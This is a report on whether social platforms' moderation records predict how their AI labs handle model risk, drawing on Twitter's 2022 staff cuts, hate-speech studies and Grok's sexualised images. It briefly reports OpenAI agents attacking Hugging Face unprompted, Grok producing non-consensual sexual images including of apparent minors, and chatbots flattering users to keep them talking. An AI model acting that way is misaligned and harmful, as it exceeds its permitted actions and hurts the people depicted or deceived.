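# Whether a firm's trust and safety record predicts how its AI lab will handle model risk

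## What a moderation record and a model-risk record are

An online service's trust and safety staff set and enforce its rules on harmful content and conduct. Several companies that now build advanced AI have done this work for years because they also run a large social platform or share an owner with one. Meta has Facebook and Instagram, Google has YouTube, Microsoft has LinkedIn, and Elon Musk controls both X (formerly Twitter) and the AI lab xAI. Each firm's moderation record consists of its rules, staffing, enforcement and measured harm over time. Outsiders ask whether that record predicts how the firm's AI lab will test, release and monitor its models, mainly because the lab's own conduct is hard to see.

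Even outsiders whom a lab admits see only part of it. In September 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was narrow, that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The public has far less information, and most of it is what a lab chooses to release. Newton (2026) pointed out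 in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* that no rule had required OpenAI to publish the details it gave about an attack by its own AI agents on another company.

A platform is easier to watch than an AI lab because its rules are public and anyone can see the posts it leaves up. Carozza and Nossel (2025), in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, say Meta's community standards run to roughly 80 pages. Both sit on the Oversight Board, the independent body Meta created to review its moderation decisions. They also say European rules require platforms to explain how their algorithms recommend content and to disclose what they take down and why.

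The figures that firms publish about themselves are a weaker part of the record. Ravi Iyer, who used to count abusive posts for Meta, said on the *Scaling Laws* podcast that Meta's staff could lower the counts partly because they had also written the definitions (Frazier, Sullivan and Iyer, 2025). If one teenager taunts another with "nice sweater", the comment breaks no rule and isn't counted. Iyer would rather ask users whether anyone has bullied them, as regulators in Australia and Britain have begun to do in surveys.

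### What the staff do

David Sullivan, who heads an industry body called the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, traced trust and safety back to the bulletin boards of the 1980s in the discussion with Frazier and colleagues. Wherever users can post, some will post harmful or illegal things, and the service needs a way to deal with them. Citron and Waldman write in *The Evolution of Trust and Safety* that by the mid-2010s the biggest social media companies had hundreds of employees doing this work, with backgrounds in law, engineering, social science and law enforcement, plus thousands of contractors.

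*Speed-Running Content Moderation*, by a former member of Meta's generative-AI safety team, describes how moderation works day to day. A platform such as Facebook has four layers: stored posts, ranking, recommendations and advertising. Staff step in more readily where the company itself is promoting the content. They train classifiers, programs that sort posts into permitted and forbidden. When users learned to misspell slurs or hide text inside images, teams began relying more on behaviour, such as how fast and in what pattern accounts reshare a post. Other measures apply before anyone posts, such as a limit on how many strangers a new account can contact. Much of the work is less dramatic than the public arguments about it. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?*, a report from the profession's 2025 conference, lists panels on apps that fake nude images, on checking users'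 ages and on using AI to automate moderation.

Safety staff at an AI lab test a model before release to learn what it can do and how it behaves when someone tries to misuse it. They build safeguards, which *Speed-Running Content Moderation* sorts into a check on what the user asks, training that shapes how the model answers, and a check on the answer. They monitor the model once people, including the company's own researchers, are using it. They also have a say in whether the company releases a model, delays it or restricts who can use it. Many labs publish a safety framework, a set of rules that links dangerous capabilities to tests, safeguards and release decisions.

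A lab's model-risk record is what it has done in testing, safeguards, monitoring and release. In AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations asked for access to much the same things, so that outsiders could assess companies' training, deployment, oversight and safeguards as well as the models themselves. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why assessments should look beyond the model. Many risks depend on whether a company's monitors cover every use of a model and on how the company responds when a model does something worrying, and a test of the finished model reveals neither.

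Large labs also employ trust and safety staff, which makes the two records somewhat harder to separate. Sullivan distinguishes these staff from the AI safety staff, who think about catastrophes, and from the "responsible AI" staff, who come from the study of bias and accountability in automated decisions. Sullivan thinks these teams do not talk to each other enough and that this makes a lab's policy decisions worse.

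### Product harm and severe risk

In this report, model risk means the harm an AI model may cause through what it outputs, does or enables. Banks use the same phrase for errors in financial models. There are two kinds of model risk, and a moderation record is much more relevant to one than to the other.

Product harm is frequent harm, mostly to individuals, from the ordinary use of an AI product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot service after her fourteen-year-old son died by suicide. He had formed an intense relationship with one of the service's chatbots. A federal judge declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and the parties settled in early 2026.

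Severe risk means rare, large-scale harm from a model's capabilities, such as major cyberattacks, loss of human control or help with biological weapons. An early example came in 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, on their own initiative. Apollo Research notes that the incident arose long before outside testers usually see a model, so no test of the final version could have caught it.

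Much of the work on product harm resembles content moderation. Platforms have long dealt with child safety, self-harm and harassment. Cases are plentiful, users complain, and staff can count complaints before and after they change a rule. Even a decade of excellent moderation may give a firm little practice at handling severe risk. Few past cases exist to learn from, the harm may begin inside the company where no user can report it, and staff have to infer the danger from tests of what a model could do. They need expertise in biology, network security or the behaviour of the models themselves.

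The resemblance has limits even for product harm. *Speed-Running Content Moderation* points out that a chatbot conversation usually involves only one person, so it lacks the reshare patterns that moderators came to depend on. There is also no post to take down, only an answer that the model is still writing.

### Prediction, and four ways conduct could carry over

A moderation record predicts a lab's conduct if someone who knows the record can guess that conduct better than someone who does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four labs in ten release models without adequate tests. If the share is six in ten among labs whose parent firms moderated badly, the record predicts. If it is still four in ten, the record is useless for this purpose, however shocking its contents. In symbols, the condition is

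P(poor lab conduct | poor moderation record) > P(poor lab conduct).

Lax moderation can predict a careless lab without causing it. The two may share a cause, such as an owner who dislikes all safety rules, which would make each a fair sign of the other. If a regulator made such a firm hire more moderators, its model tests would not improve, and once the owner sold the company, its moderation record would no longer predict how the lab handles model risk.

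Carry-over, the persistence of safety conduct from one part or period of a firm to another, could happen in at least four ways, each of which would leave different evidence.

The simplest reason a firm's moderation record might predict how its lab handles model risk is that the same leaders make the decisions in both places. Carozza and Nossel recall that Musk, on buying Twitter, announced a new and diverse moderation body, then two months later dissolved the existing advisory council. If a leader's attitude carries over, the platform and the lab should loosen or tighten their safeguards at about the same time, the handling of severe risk should change as much as the handling of product harm, and a change of leader should reverse the effect. But leaders also copy each other. Platformer reports that Musk's cuts to moderation at X inspired Mark Zuckerberg to follow, more cautiously, at Meta.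 When a whole industry cuts moderation at once, a firm's record is weaker evidence about that firm in particular.

Shared staff and tools would have a narrower effect. We would expect the lab to employ former moderators, use moderation classifiers in its chatbot, and handle abusive images and chats with minors well, but we would expect no visible benefit for biological or cyber risk. Skilled people also leave. Sullivan says that many of those whom Twitter and other companies laid off have moved to smaller platforms, universities, suppliers and AI work. The experience people gained while a platform moderated well may therefore end up improving another firm's lab.

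Iyer's argument is about commercial incentives. Iyer says the "original sin" of social media was the belief that more use always means more value to the user, and a chatbot that flatters people to keep them talking repeats that mistake. If incentives were the main link between a firm's moderation record and its handling of model risk, its lab would be weakest where safety reduces usage or advertising revenue. It would be more reliable where safety has little effect on either, as when a chatbot refuses to discuss nerve agents, a topic few customers will miss. A lab with the same business model but no platform in its past would behave the same way, so knowing the moderation record would add little to knowing the business model. Legal incentives also differ between platforms and chatbots. In the United States, Section 230 generally shields platforms from liability for what users post, but Carozza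 and Nossel report that legal experts largely expect chatbots to have no such protection, so a firm that was relaxed about other people's posts has a new reason to worry about its own model's answers.

Routines and culture are the slowest route and the hardest to observe from outside. Evidence for this route would include habits that survive a change of leadership, and a closer resemblance between units that share managers and review procedures than between a platform and an established lab that the firm bought. Organisational researchers have studied habits of this kind in other industries as "safety culture". Citron and Waldman argue that trust and safety is turning from a broad effort to keep online spaces healthy into compliance and paperwork, a habit that might spread in this way. A lab with the same habit would complete every step in its safety framework but do little about a danger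 the framework didn't cover.

### The argument over moderation's lessons

The public debate is mostly about whether AI companies *should* learn from moderation, rather than whether a firm's moderation record predicts how its AI lab will behave. These questions differ because a firm with a very poor record can still learn from it. But the debate is relevant to the prediction, because moderation skills can improve a lab's conduct only if the lab can use them.

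Former platform staff and members of the Oversight Board tend to think the lessons of content moderation apply to AI. Carozza and Nossel want chatbot users to be able to contest false or harmful answers and to reach a human in severe cases. They would use international human rights law to decide when a model may restrict expression, as the Board does for posts. In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, Vykhrest (2025) draws on a career that included TikTok's safety teams and argues for building safety in from the start, mixing engineers with other experts on teams, and disclosing failures before someone leaks them. Vykhrest recalls that platforms took years to set up a shared database for spotting terrorist content, and says AI is spreading too fast to allow the same delay. But Vykhrest concedes that the most advanced models raise new technical problems, including alignment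 (getting a model to pursue what its makers intend) and autonomous action. This is a large concession because these problems make up a good part of severe risk, while most of the examples on this side of the debate, such as distressed teenagers and defamed businesses, are product harms.

Others stress how far apart the fields are. Stamos's Stanford lecture slides, *AI Safety Part I*, divide "AI safety" into separate communities with separate questions. Alignment researchers ask whether AI will kill us, while trust and safety people ask how others are misusing AI now. At a 2024 conference session, Dave Willner of Stanford saw growing contact between the communities but significant gaps in practice, according to eTrade for all's summary, *Why trust and safety discussions are key to AI safety*. Lazar and Nelson (2023) observed in *AI safety on whose terms?* that the major AI companies were reportedly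 investing in AI safety research while cutting their trust and safety teams. If those reports were right, they are evidence against carry-over between the two kinds of work.

On 18 September 2026, the day the evaluators' open letter appeared, David Sacks attacked it in a post titled *This is Trust & Safety 2.0* (Sacks, 2026). CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* describes him as a top adviser on AI to President Trump. Sacks argued that social media companies had created trust and safety teams to censor conservatives and dissidents, and that embedded evaluators would become "the new trust-and-safety layer" inside AI companies. He called the evaluators "EA minders", after effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with long ties to AI safety.

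Three days later Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) made a similar case and named Aviv Ovadya. In 2021 Ovadya had proposed to Facebook's Oversight Board that the company could delay Donald Trump's posts or limit their frequency instead of simply banning or restoring his account. In 2023 Ovadya joined a committee advising OpenAI on grants for public participation in AI rules.

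One adviser on a grants committee is weak evidence for so broad a claim, and none of the letter's five conditions concerns what users or models may say. Sacks's continuity also differs from the kind an outsider needs. It comes from people who move between fields, and it would exist whether a firm moderated well or badly.

Mike Masnick, writing on Techdirt in July 2026, rejects the premise, arguing that nearly all trust and safety work has nothing to do with removing content. That is probably an overstatement. *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, by a former Meta employee who is not hostile to the profession, describes an entire apparatus built around the single decision of whether a post stays up or comes down.

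Neither camp offers much comparison of a firm's two records, but Carozza and Nossel give one. In December 2025, Meta had roughly 80 pages of rules for social media, while its published use policy for its AI ran to just over three. Page counts are a crude measure, and a company's internal guidelines can be much longer than its public ones. But Meta had spent years working out in public what counts as impersonation or disinformation, and its AI policy banned both with little of that detail.

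## Twitter's moderation cuts after 2022 and what was measured

Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022, promising looser moderation and fewer spam bots, and renamed it X the following July. Most of the remaining staff left within a month of the sale. Because the sale had a known date, a regulator could ask for staff numbers, and researchers could count hateful posts, from before and after it. These figures are the natural starting point for predicting how Musk's AI lab, xAI, will behave.

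### Who left

X Corp., which ran Twitter, provided the staff numbers in response to a legal notice from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024) includes the company's answers.

| Staff worldwide | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| All trust and safety staff, with contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
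| Employed moderators | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Contracted moderators | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |

Four in five of Twitter's safety engineers left, compared with about one in eight contracted moderators. The overall reduction was only 30% because contracted moderators made up most of the total. If that total includes the engineers and moderators, as its label suggests, the rest of the trust and safety staff fell from 1,063 people to 438.

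Contracted moderators mostly review posts that users or software have already flagged. Engineers build and repair the systems that find those posts, sort the queue and limit how widely a post spreads. After the engineers leave, these systems keep running for a while but get worse as users find ways around them, so seven months of data would probably miss much of the damage. The engineers' skills were also the closest to those an AI lab needs to build its safeguards. If good moderation habits reach a lab partly through shared staff, then by mid-2023 Musk had lost most of the people who could have brought them.

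The cuts are weaker evidence about Musk's view of safety in particular. Musk told the BBC in April 2023 that the company had gone from just under 8,000 employees to about 1,500, a cut of roughly 80%, so safety engineers left at about the same rate as everyone else. Musk did not protect safety work when cutting costs, but these numbers give little reason to think he singled it out.

Some gaps may also predate the sale. X Corp. told eSafety that Twitter had no full-time staff working only on hateful conduct on either date. Twitter used no automated tools to find hate in direct messages. Over the sixteen months the notice covered, it identified 18 hateful direct messages, all from user reports.

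Musk's broken promises may be more informative than the head count. On 28 October 2022, he announced a new moderation council and promised that no major content decisions or account reinstatements would happen before it met. On 25 November, Twitter announced an amnesty for banned accounts, and X Corp. later confirmed to eSafety that no outside body had replaced the advisory council Musk dissolved. Outsiders have reason to consider this record when they read safety commitments from Musk's other companies.

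The figures come from X Corp. itself. eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff* describes several of the answers X submitted by the deadline as incorrect, irrelevant or significantly incomplete. eSafety issued a formal notice of non-compliance, though it counted later corrections in X's favour. In March 2024, eSafety sent X and five other services notices with questions about terrorist material. X challenged its notice at a tribunal, and eSafety published its report without any answers from X, so the detailed staffing series stops in May 2023.

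### How Twitter handled reports

X Corp. also told eSafety how quickly Twitter responded to user reports of hateful conduct. The median response time rose from 10 hours before the sale to 12 hours after it for tweets, and from 16 hours to 28 for direct messages. The delay for direct messages matters more because user reports were Twitter's only way to find hateful conduct there.

In Australia, the share of reports that Twitter upheld fell from 0.86% before the sale (about 7,400 of 865,000) to 0.75% after it (about 6,200 of 830,000). The first period lasted about nine months and the second about seven, so reports per day rose by roughly 23% while upheld reports per day rose by about 7%. Twitter rejected more than 99% of reports in both periods, and eSafety saw no significant difference in how the company treated them before and after the sale.

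A low share of upheld reports is hard to interpret because it can result from users reporting posts they merely dislike or from a company applying its rules too narrowly. A company can also change the rules. In April 2023 Twitter deleted protections for transgender people from its hateful conduct policy, so moderators applying the new rules correctly could leave up a post they would have removed under the old ones.

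Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, put more weight on the combination of fewer staff and returning accounts, which she called "a bit of a perfect storm" in eSafety's press release. She said a platform that both cut staff and reinstated accounts would almost inevitably become more toxic. X Corp. had reinstated 6,103 accounts, which eSafety took to be the Australian figure, including 194 that had been suspended for hateful conduct. Media outlets reported 62,000 reinstatements worldwide. X Corp. said it had assessed the risk of every reinstated account but had placed none under extra scrutiny afterwards. Inman Grant's forecast is plausible, but eSafety's figures measure how the company responded to complaints and don't show how much hate users saw.

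### Counting hateful posts

Several groups of researchers tried to measure hate speech on Twitter directly. For *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023), Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues built the word list that later studies reused. They gathered words typical of hateful Reddit forums, and three people scored each word from 0 (not hateful) to 2 (always hateful). The team kept the 49 words that had a combined score of at least 4 and that people used in the same sense on Twitter.

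Using that list, they followed 195 users who posted hateful tweets in October or November 2022. The share of hate in these users' tweets quadrupled just after the sale, then settled at a level that was still usually higher than on the worst days of the previous month. The fourfold jump probably overstates the change, because the team chose users who had posted hate at some point in the two months. If more people did so in November, the sample would contain more people whose worst days fell in that month.

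*X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025) is the longer study, covering January 2022 to 9 June 2023, around when Musk stepped down as chief executive. Each day the researchers picked five random five-minute windows and collected English-language posts containing a word on the list. They dropped one slur about intellectual disability because people often used it as a general insult. They then scored the posts with Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how likely a comment is to be rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. They kept only posts that scored at least 0.7 for toxicity, and removed those above 0.3 for sexual content because many matching posts were pornographic.

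The researchers judged 44 of 100 random posts from before the filtering to be clearly harmful, compared with 91 harmful posts out of 100 that passed the filter. Most of the remaining errors were pornography or posts in which people condemned or reclaimed a slur. The method counts overt slurs, mostly one racist, one homophobic and one transphobic term, so it misses hate that avoids the listed words, including the coded language extremist groups use to evade moderators.

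Hateful posts might increase simply because people post more. To check this, Hickey and colleagues collected a baseline sample of posts containing the common words "thing", "any" or "tell". X cut off the researchers' access to its data during the study, so they had to leave December 2022 out of the baseline and use only a single five-minute window a day for 2023.

The estimated number of hateful posts rose about 50%, from 2,179 a week before the sale to 3,246 after it, while baseline posts rose 8%. Without the worst week, in April 2023, when a beer company's advertisement with a transgender performer caused a furious row, the increase was 44%. The increase also held with a different filter and with reposts removed. But the sample contained only about 3,000 hateful posts. The weekly estimates are scaled up from 25 minutes of posts a day, which included roughly 38 hateful posts a week before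 the sale and 56 after. Those counts are large enough to show a rise but too small to show in detail how it changed over time.

Hickey and colleagues found that weekly likes on hateful posts rose 70% after the sale, from 4,158 to 7,066. Their introduction also gives 70%, but their abstract incorrectly says that likes doubled. Their figures for the rise in baseline likes are inconsistent. The introduction gives 4% and the results section gives 24%, while the weekly averages, 64.0 million before the sale and 84.6 million after it, imply 32%. Even if the rise was 32%, likes on hateful posts grew considerably faster than likes in general.

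The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism, also found an increase. It counted English-language antisemitic tweets from June 2022 to February 2023, and its figures, which eSafety cites, show the weekly average rising 106%, from 6,204 before the sale to 12,762 after it. *X-posing Free Speech* (2024) used a list of 32 ethnic slurs to collect tweets from the month before and the month after the sale, and aimed to map how users interacted around them. *Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?* (2022) studied accounts instead of words. Its statistical tables show that engagement also rose among users in general after the sale, which is a reason to distrust any count of hateful activity that lacks a baseline.

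### Did the cuts cause the rise?

Overt hate in English almost certainly increased, but it is much less certain that the staff cuts caused the increase. Hickey and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their methods could not prove a causal link to Musk's takeover, and the 2025 paper repeats the warning.

The main difficulty in attributing the increase to the cuts is timing. Hickey and colleagues found that the increase began just before Musk owned the company, while the engineers still worked there. They suggest that users expected looser rules and began to test them. If so, Musk's reputation affected users before he had made any changes. Cuts made in November cannot explain an increase that was already under way in October, but they may help explain why the higher level lasted until at least May 2023.

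Banned accounts also returned in the same months, and the United States held midterm elections in November, which probably produced hateful posts on every platform. Some environmental activists went quiet, and other users moved to Mastodon, Threads or Bluesky. Departures alone are a poor explanation for the increase in hate, because they would raise its share of all posts, but the researchers found that the number of hateful posts had risen.

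The study did not compare Twitter with another platform, so the 50% increase it found includes any change that was happening across the internet. Counting the same slurs on Reddit over the same seventeen months would have shown how much of the increase was not specific to Twitter.

Even after Hickey and colleagues removed the worst week for each slur, posts with the transphobic slur rose by about 260%, compared with 42% for the racist slur and about 30% for the homophobic one. Twitter had dropped its protections for transgender people in April 2023, so the largest rise came in the category where the company had visibly loosened its rules. But transgender people were also an unusually prominent topic in American politics that spring, and the researchers noticed that transphobic posts were the most likely to mention politicians.

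The evidence indicates that overt hate rose, and that Musk's arrival, the amnesty and the rule changes plausibly encouraged it, but it doesn't show how much losing staff contributed. The cuts, the amnesty and the rule changes still help predict how Musk might run an AI lab, because they are documented decisions whatever their effect on hate. But someone who thinks the cuts did little damage will be less alarmed by the prospect of similar cuts in a lab.

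### Posts or views

X replied that such studies counted the wrong thing. In March 2023 its safety account wrote that its main measure was views of hate speech (which it calls impressions), "not the number of Tweets containing slurs". It pointed out that most uses of slurs are not hateful, and cited an analysis by the software firm Sprinklr in which hateful posts got 67% fewer views each than non-toxic posts containing slurs. Under a policy it called "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", X left some rule-breaking posts up but labelled them and showed them to fewer people. It told eSafety that by July 2023 it had labelled more than 700,000 posts and that each got 81% less reach than a "healthy" post.

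Measuring hate speech by views makes sense because a slur that nobody sees does little harm. For this reason, some platforms publish an estimate of prevalence, the share of all content views that go to rule-breaking content. X's figures instead compare views per post for hateful and ordinary posts at a single time, so they cannot show whether total views of hate rose or fell after the sale. If the number of hateful posts rises by 50% and each gets as many views as before, total views of hateful posts also rise by 50%, even if an ordinary post still gets three times as many views as a hateful one.

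Hickey and colleagues had no view counts from before the sale, so they used likes as a substitute. In the 2023 data, likes and views matched fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.61 (1 would be a perfect match). The average hateful post received 2.4 likes before the sale and 2.7 after it. Likes per post should probably have fallen if X had been hiding such posts more effectively, although a more sympathetic audience will give more likes for the same number of views. X began labelling posts only in April 2023, so the study barely covers the policy the company was defending. X could have settled the question by publishing weekly total views of hateful posts for 2022 and 2023.

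### Spam, where Musk wanted more enforcement

Hickey and colleagues found no sign that spam fell after the sale, although Musk had promised to crack down on it. This suggests that the owner's attitude doesn't explain everything, because spam should then have fallen even if hate rose. The researchers looked for three signs that accounts were coordinated: posting identical strings of hashtags, reposting the same unusual posts, and being active at the same times. None of the three groups of accounts became significantly less active after the sale. Posts promoting particular cryptocurrencies or shares had been declining but began to increase.

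The measures are rough, and one classed the National Basketball Association's official account as part of a coordinated network. The 2023 paper also reported one improvement, a drop in "astroturf" bots, which fake grassroots support for politicians. Still, the failure to reduce spam suggests that lost capacity mattered as well as the owner's preferences. Hickey and colleagues thought a likely explanation was that staff who removed bots had left. An AI lab could fail in the same way if its leaders wanted strong safeguards but had let go of the people who knew how to build them.

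### The machine-learning ethics team

One small group at Twitter did work much closer to an AI lab's. The Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team, led by the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury, studied the company's own algorithms. In 2021 it found that Twitter's automatic photo cropping slightly favoured white people over Black people and women over men, and the company largely stopped using it. Team members also worked on a study that found Twitter's ranked timeline amplified mainstream right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones in six of the seven countries examined. Twitter published both results even though they reflected poorly on its algorithms.

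The layoffs of early November 2022 removed almost the entire team. Its closure bears more directly on model risk than any of the hate figures do, because the team tested what a model did and told the public. The same owner cut moderation and algorithm testing within days of each other, which would be expected if the two cuts had a common cause. But the owner was cutting about half of the company at the time, including many small teams that brought in no obvious revenue. The team's work was also on bias and fairness, which are quite different from risks such as biological weapons or loss of human control.

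eSafety later asked whether Twitter had tested its recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what users see, to reduce the risk of amplifying hateful conduct. It gave audits, risk assessments and controlled experiments as examples of what would count. X Corp.'s answer was no. No earlier answer exists for comparison, so nobody can tell from this whether such tests had ever taken place.

### Regulators in 2025 and 2026

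Most of what outsiders have learned since 2023 comes from European regulators. On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first decision against any company for breaking the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms. The breaches concerned transparency rather than poor moderation, and included paid blue checkmarks that deceived users and an inadequate public archive of advertisements (Pingen 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). According to CADE Project's *Commission fines X €120 million for breaching transparency rules*, the Commission also found that X's terms of service and procedures prevented meaningful research into harmful content. These restrictions made X's moderation record harder to check, which is a poor sign for outsiders who hope to examine an AI lab with the same owner.

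In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's proposals to correct these breaches, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). The investigation into illegal content on X continued after the fine. In January 2026 the Commission also widened its inquiry into whether X manages the risks of its recommender systems, and on the same day it announced a separate investigation of xAI's chatbot (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The fact that the Commission opened these investigations does not establish anything about the company's conduct.

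Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, has come closer to judging the moderation itself. In May Ofcom (2026) accepted a public commitment from X to review suspected illegal hate and terrorist content within an average of 24 hours of a British user reporting it through a dedicated tool. X also promised to review at least 85% of these reports within 48 hours and to send Ofcom data every quarter. The agreement followed months of regulatory pressure (Reuters, *X agrees to British crackdown on hate speech and militant content*, 2026). Good Law Project, a campaign group that had pressed for action, says Ofcom's own research had found such content widespread and poorly moderated. The group describes the deadlines as times for removing posts, but according to Ofcom's statement, X committed only to reviewing them.

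The new British target is not comparable with the 12-hour median X Corp. gave eSafety for 2023, although it looks slower. The target is an average, which a few very slow cases can raise while leaving a median almost unchanged, and it covers terrorist material as well as hate.

X filed its first quarterly data in October 2026. Ofcom concluded that reviews had become faster but remained concerned about how effectively X was taking down illegal content, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) described the remaining concerns as serious. The improvement so far is in speed, the easiest part of the job to measure, and a company can meet a review deadline by making quick, bad decisions. The improvement also came after a regulator demanded it. Ofcom's pressure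 may keep X's reviews fast for British users, but an AI lab will face no similar pressure unless a regulator has comparable power over how it tests and releases models.

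## xAI: an AI lab with the same owner as X

Musk founded xAI in 2023, months after the cuts at Twitter, to compete with AI labs that had started several years earlier. Its main product is Grok, a chatbot with its own website and app and a public account on X, where anyone can watch it answer requests. xAI merged with X in 2025, and Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought the combined firm in February 2026. The lab became SpaceXAI in July, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. In October Musk said it would become SpaceXSI because President Trump had called for the term "Super Intelligence", according to Chu (2026) in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*.

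Twitter had already lost most of its safety engineers when xAI started, so the lab never had a strong moderation team to borrow from. Until they merged in 2025, the platform and the lab were separate companies, and their most obvious link was their owner. After the merger they could also share staff, tools and routines. From then on, a harmful image that Grok posted on X was part of both the platform's safety record and the lab's, because the lab's model had made it and the platform's moderators had left it up.

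### Few safety staff and no clear contact

Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin give the fullest account of safety work inside X and xAI in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation from February 2026. It draws on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of the two firms, some of them anonymous. Two people said that xAI's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams.

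That team's job was to prevent major harms, such as someone using Grok to build a cyberweapon. Its head count is therefore better evidence about severe risk than about fake nudes, although *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) lists it among the failures behind them. A small group of senior leaders in charge of product safety, AI safety and model behaviour had other key responsibilities. Three of them announced in early December 2025 that they were leaving, the same month that xAI made its image editor available to every X user.

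Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities and that such images might be illegal. The teams also struggled to work out whom to contact at xAI.

X's filters were also poorly suited to the problem. X typically found child sexual abuse material by comparing images with a database of known illegal ones. An image Grok has just altered is new, so it matches nothing in the database.

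Meanwhile xAI was loosening its rules on sexual material. It had originally told the people who label Grok's training data to skip such material, so that the chatbot would not learn to produce it. In spring 2025 it asked staff to sign a waiver accepting that they would work with this content, and by summer it had dropped the old rule. From that spring onwards, one person who worked on the image generator often saw requests to "undress" someone, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. In June an X post about the problem got more than 27 million views. Management therefore had at least six months' notice, from staff and the public, before the episode that made the problem widely known.

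### Three million images in eleven days

On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. Users then flooded the chatbot's X account with requests to undress women and children in ordinary photographs, and Grok posted the results in public. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days beginning with Musk's posts, about 14 times the 311,762 in the nine days before.

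The best-known estimate of how many were sexual comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit. It drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January, and used AI to help sort them. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 (65%) were sexualised, and 101 of those appeared to show children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million, the sample implies about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appear to show children.

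Sampling error in the larger figure is small because the sample was so big, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.97 to 3.03 million. The interval for images of children is proportionally wider, at about 19,000 to 28,000, because it is based on only 101 pictures. Judging a person's age from a picture adds further error that these intervals don't include.

The Center's definition of a sexualised image matters more than the margin of error. It counted an image if it showed someone in a sexual position, in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Musk's bikini picture would count, and so would a picture of an imaginary adult in swimwear, because the definition doesn't depend on whether the person was real or had objected. heise online's *Analyses* called the images "deepfakes", which usually means fakes of real people, but neither estimate was limited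 to those.

Readers may also question the Center's impartiality, because Musk sued it in 2023 over its research into hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending in January 2026. Still, two other measurements broadly agree with the Center's estimate. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to detect women and another to detect sexual content in 525,000 of the images, then checked a selection by hand. They cautiously estimated that at least 41% of Grok's images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that about half of 20,000 Grok images from the last week of December showed people, mostly women, in minimal clothing.

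All three measurements cover only what Grok posted on X. AI Forensics found that the chatbot's website and app could produce far more explicit pictures, and nobody outside the company can count those. Even the public total far exceeded anything researchers had seen before. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for faked sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

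### Replies, restrictions and lawsuits

The first reply was a post from Grok's own account: "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them" (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). The chatbot runs that account, so the post may not have been a considered statement by anyone at xAI. An X spokesperson put the responsibility on users, telling reporters that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to TechSpot.

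Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok" and that the chatbot would refuse to produce anything illegal. He blamed any unexpected behaviour on users hacking its prompts and said the company fixed such bugs at once. He denied knowing only of naked images, but the accusation was about sexualised images of children, whether or not they were naked. His denial is also hard to reconcile with a worker's estimate that Grok had been agreeing to nine in ten "undress" requests since the spring.

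On 8 January, X limited Grok's image creation on the platform to paying users. On 14 January, the date given in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, it stopped Grok's X account from making images of real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January.

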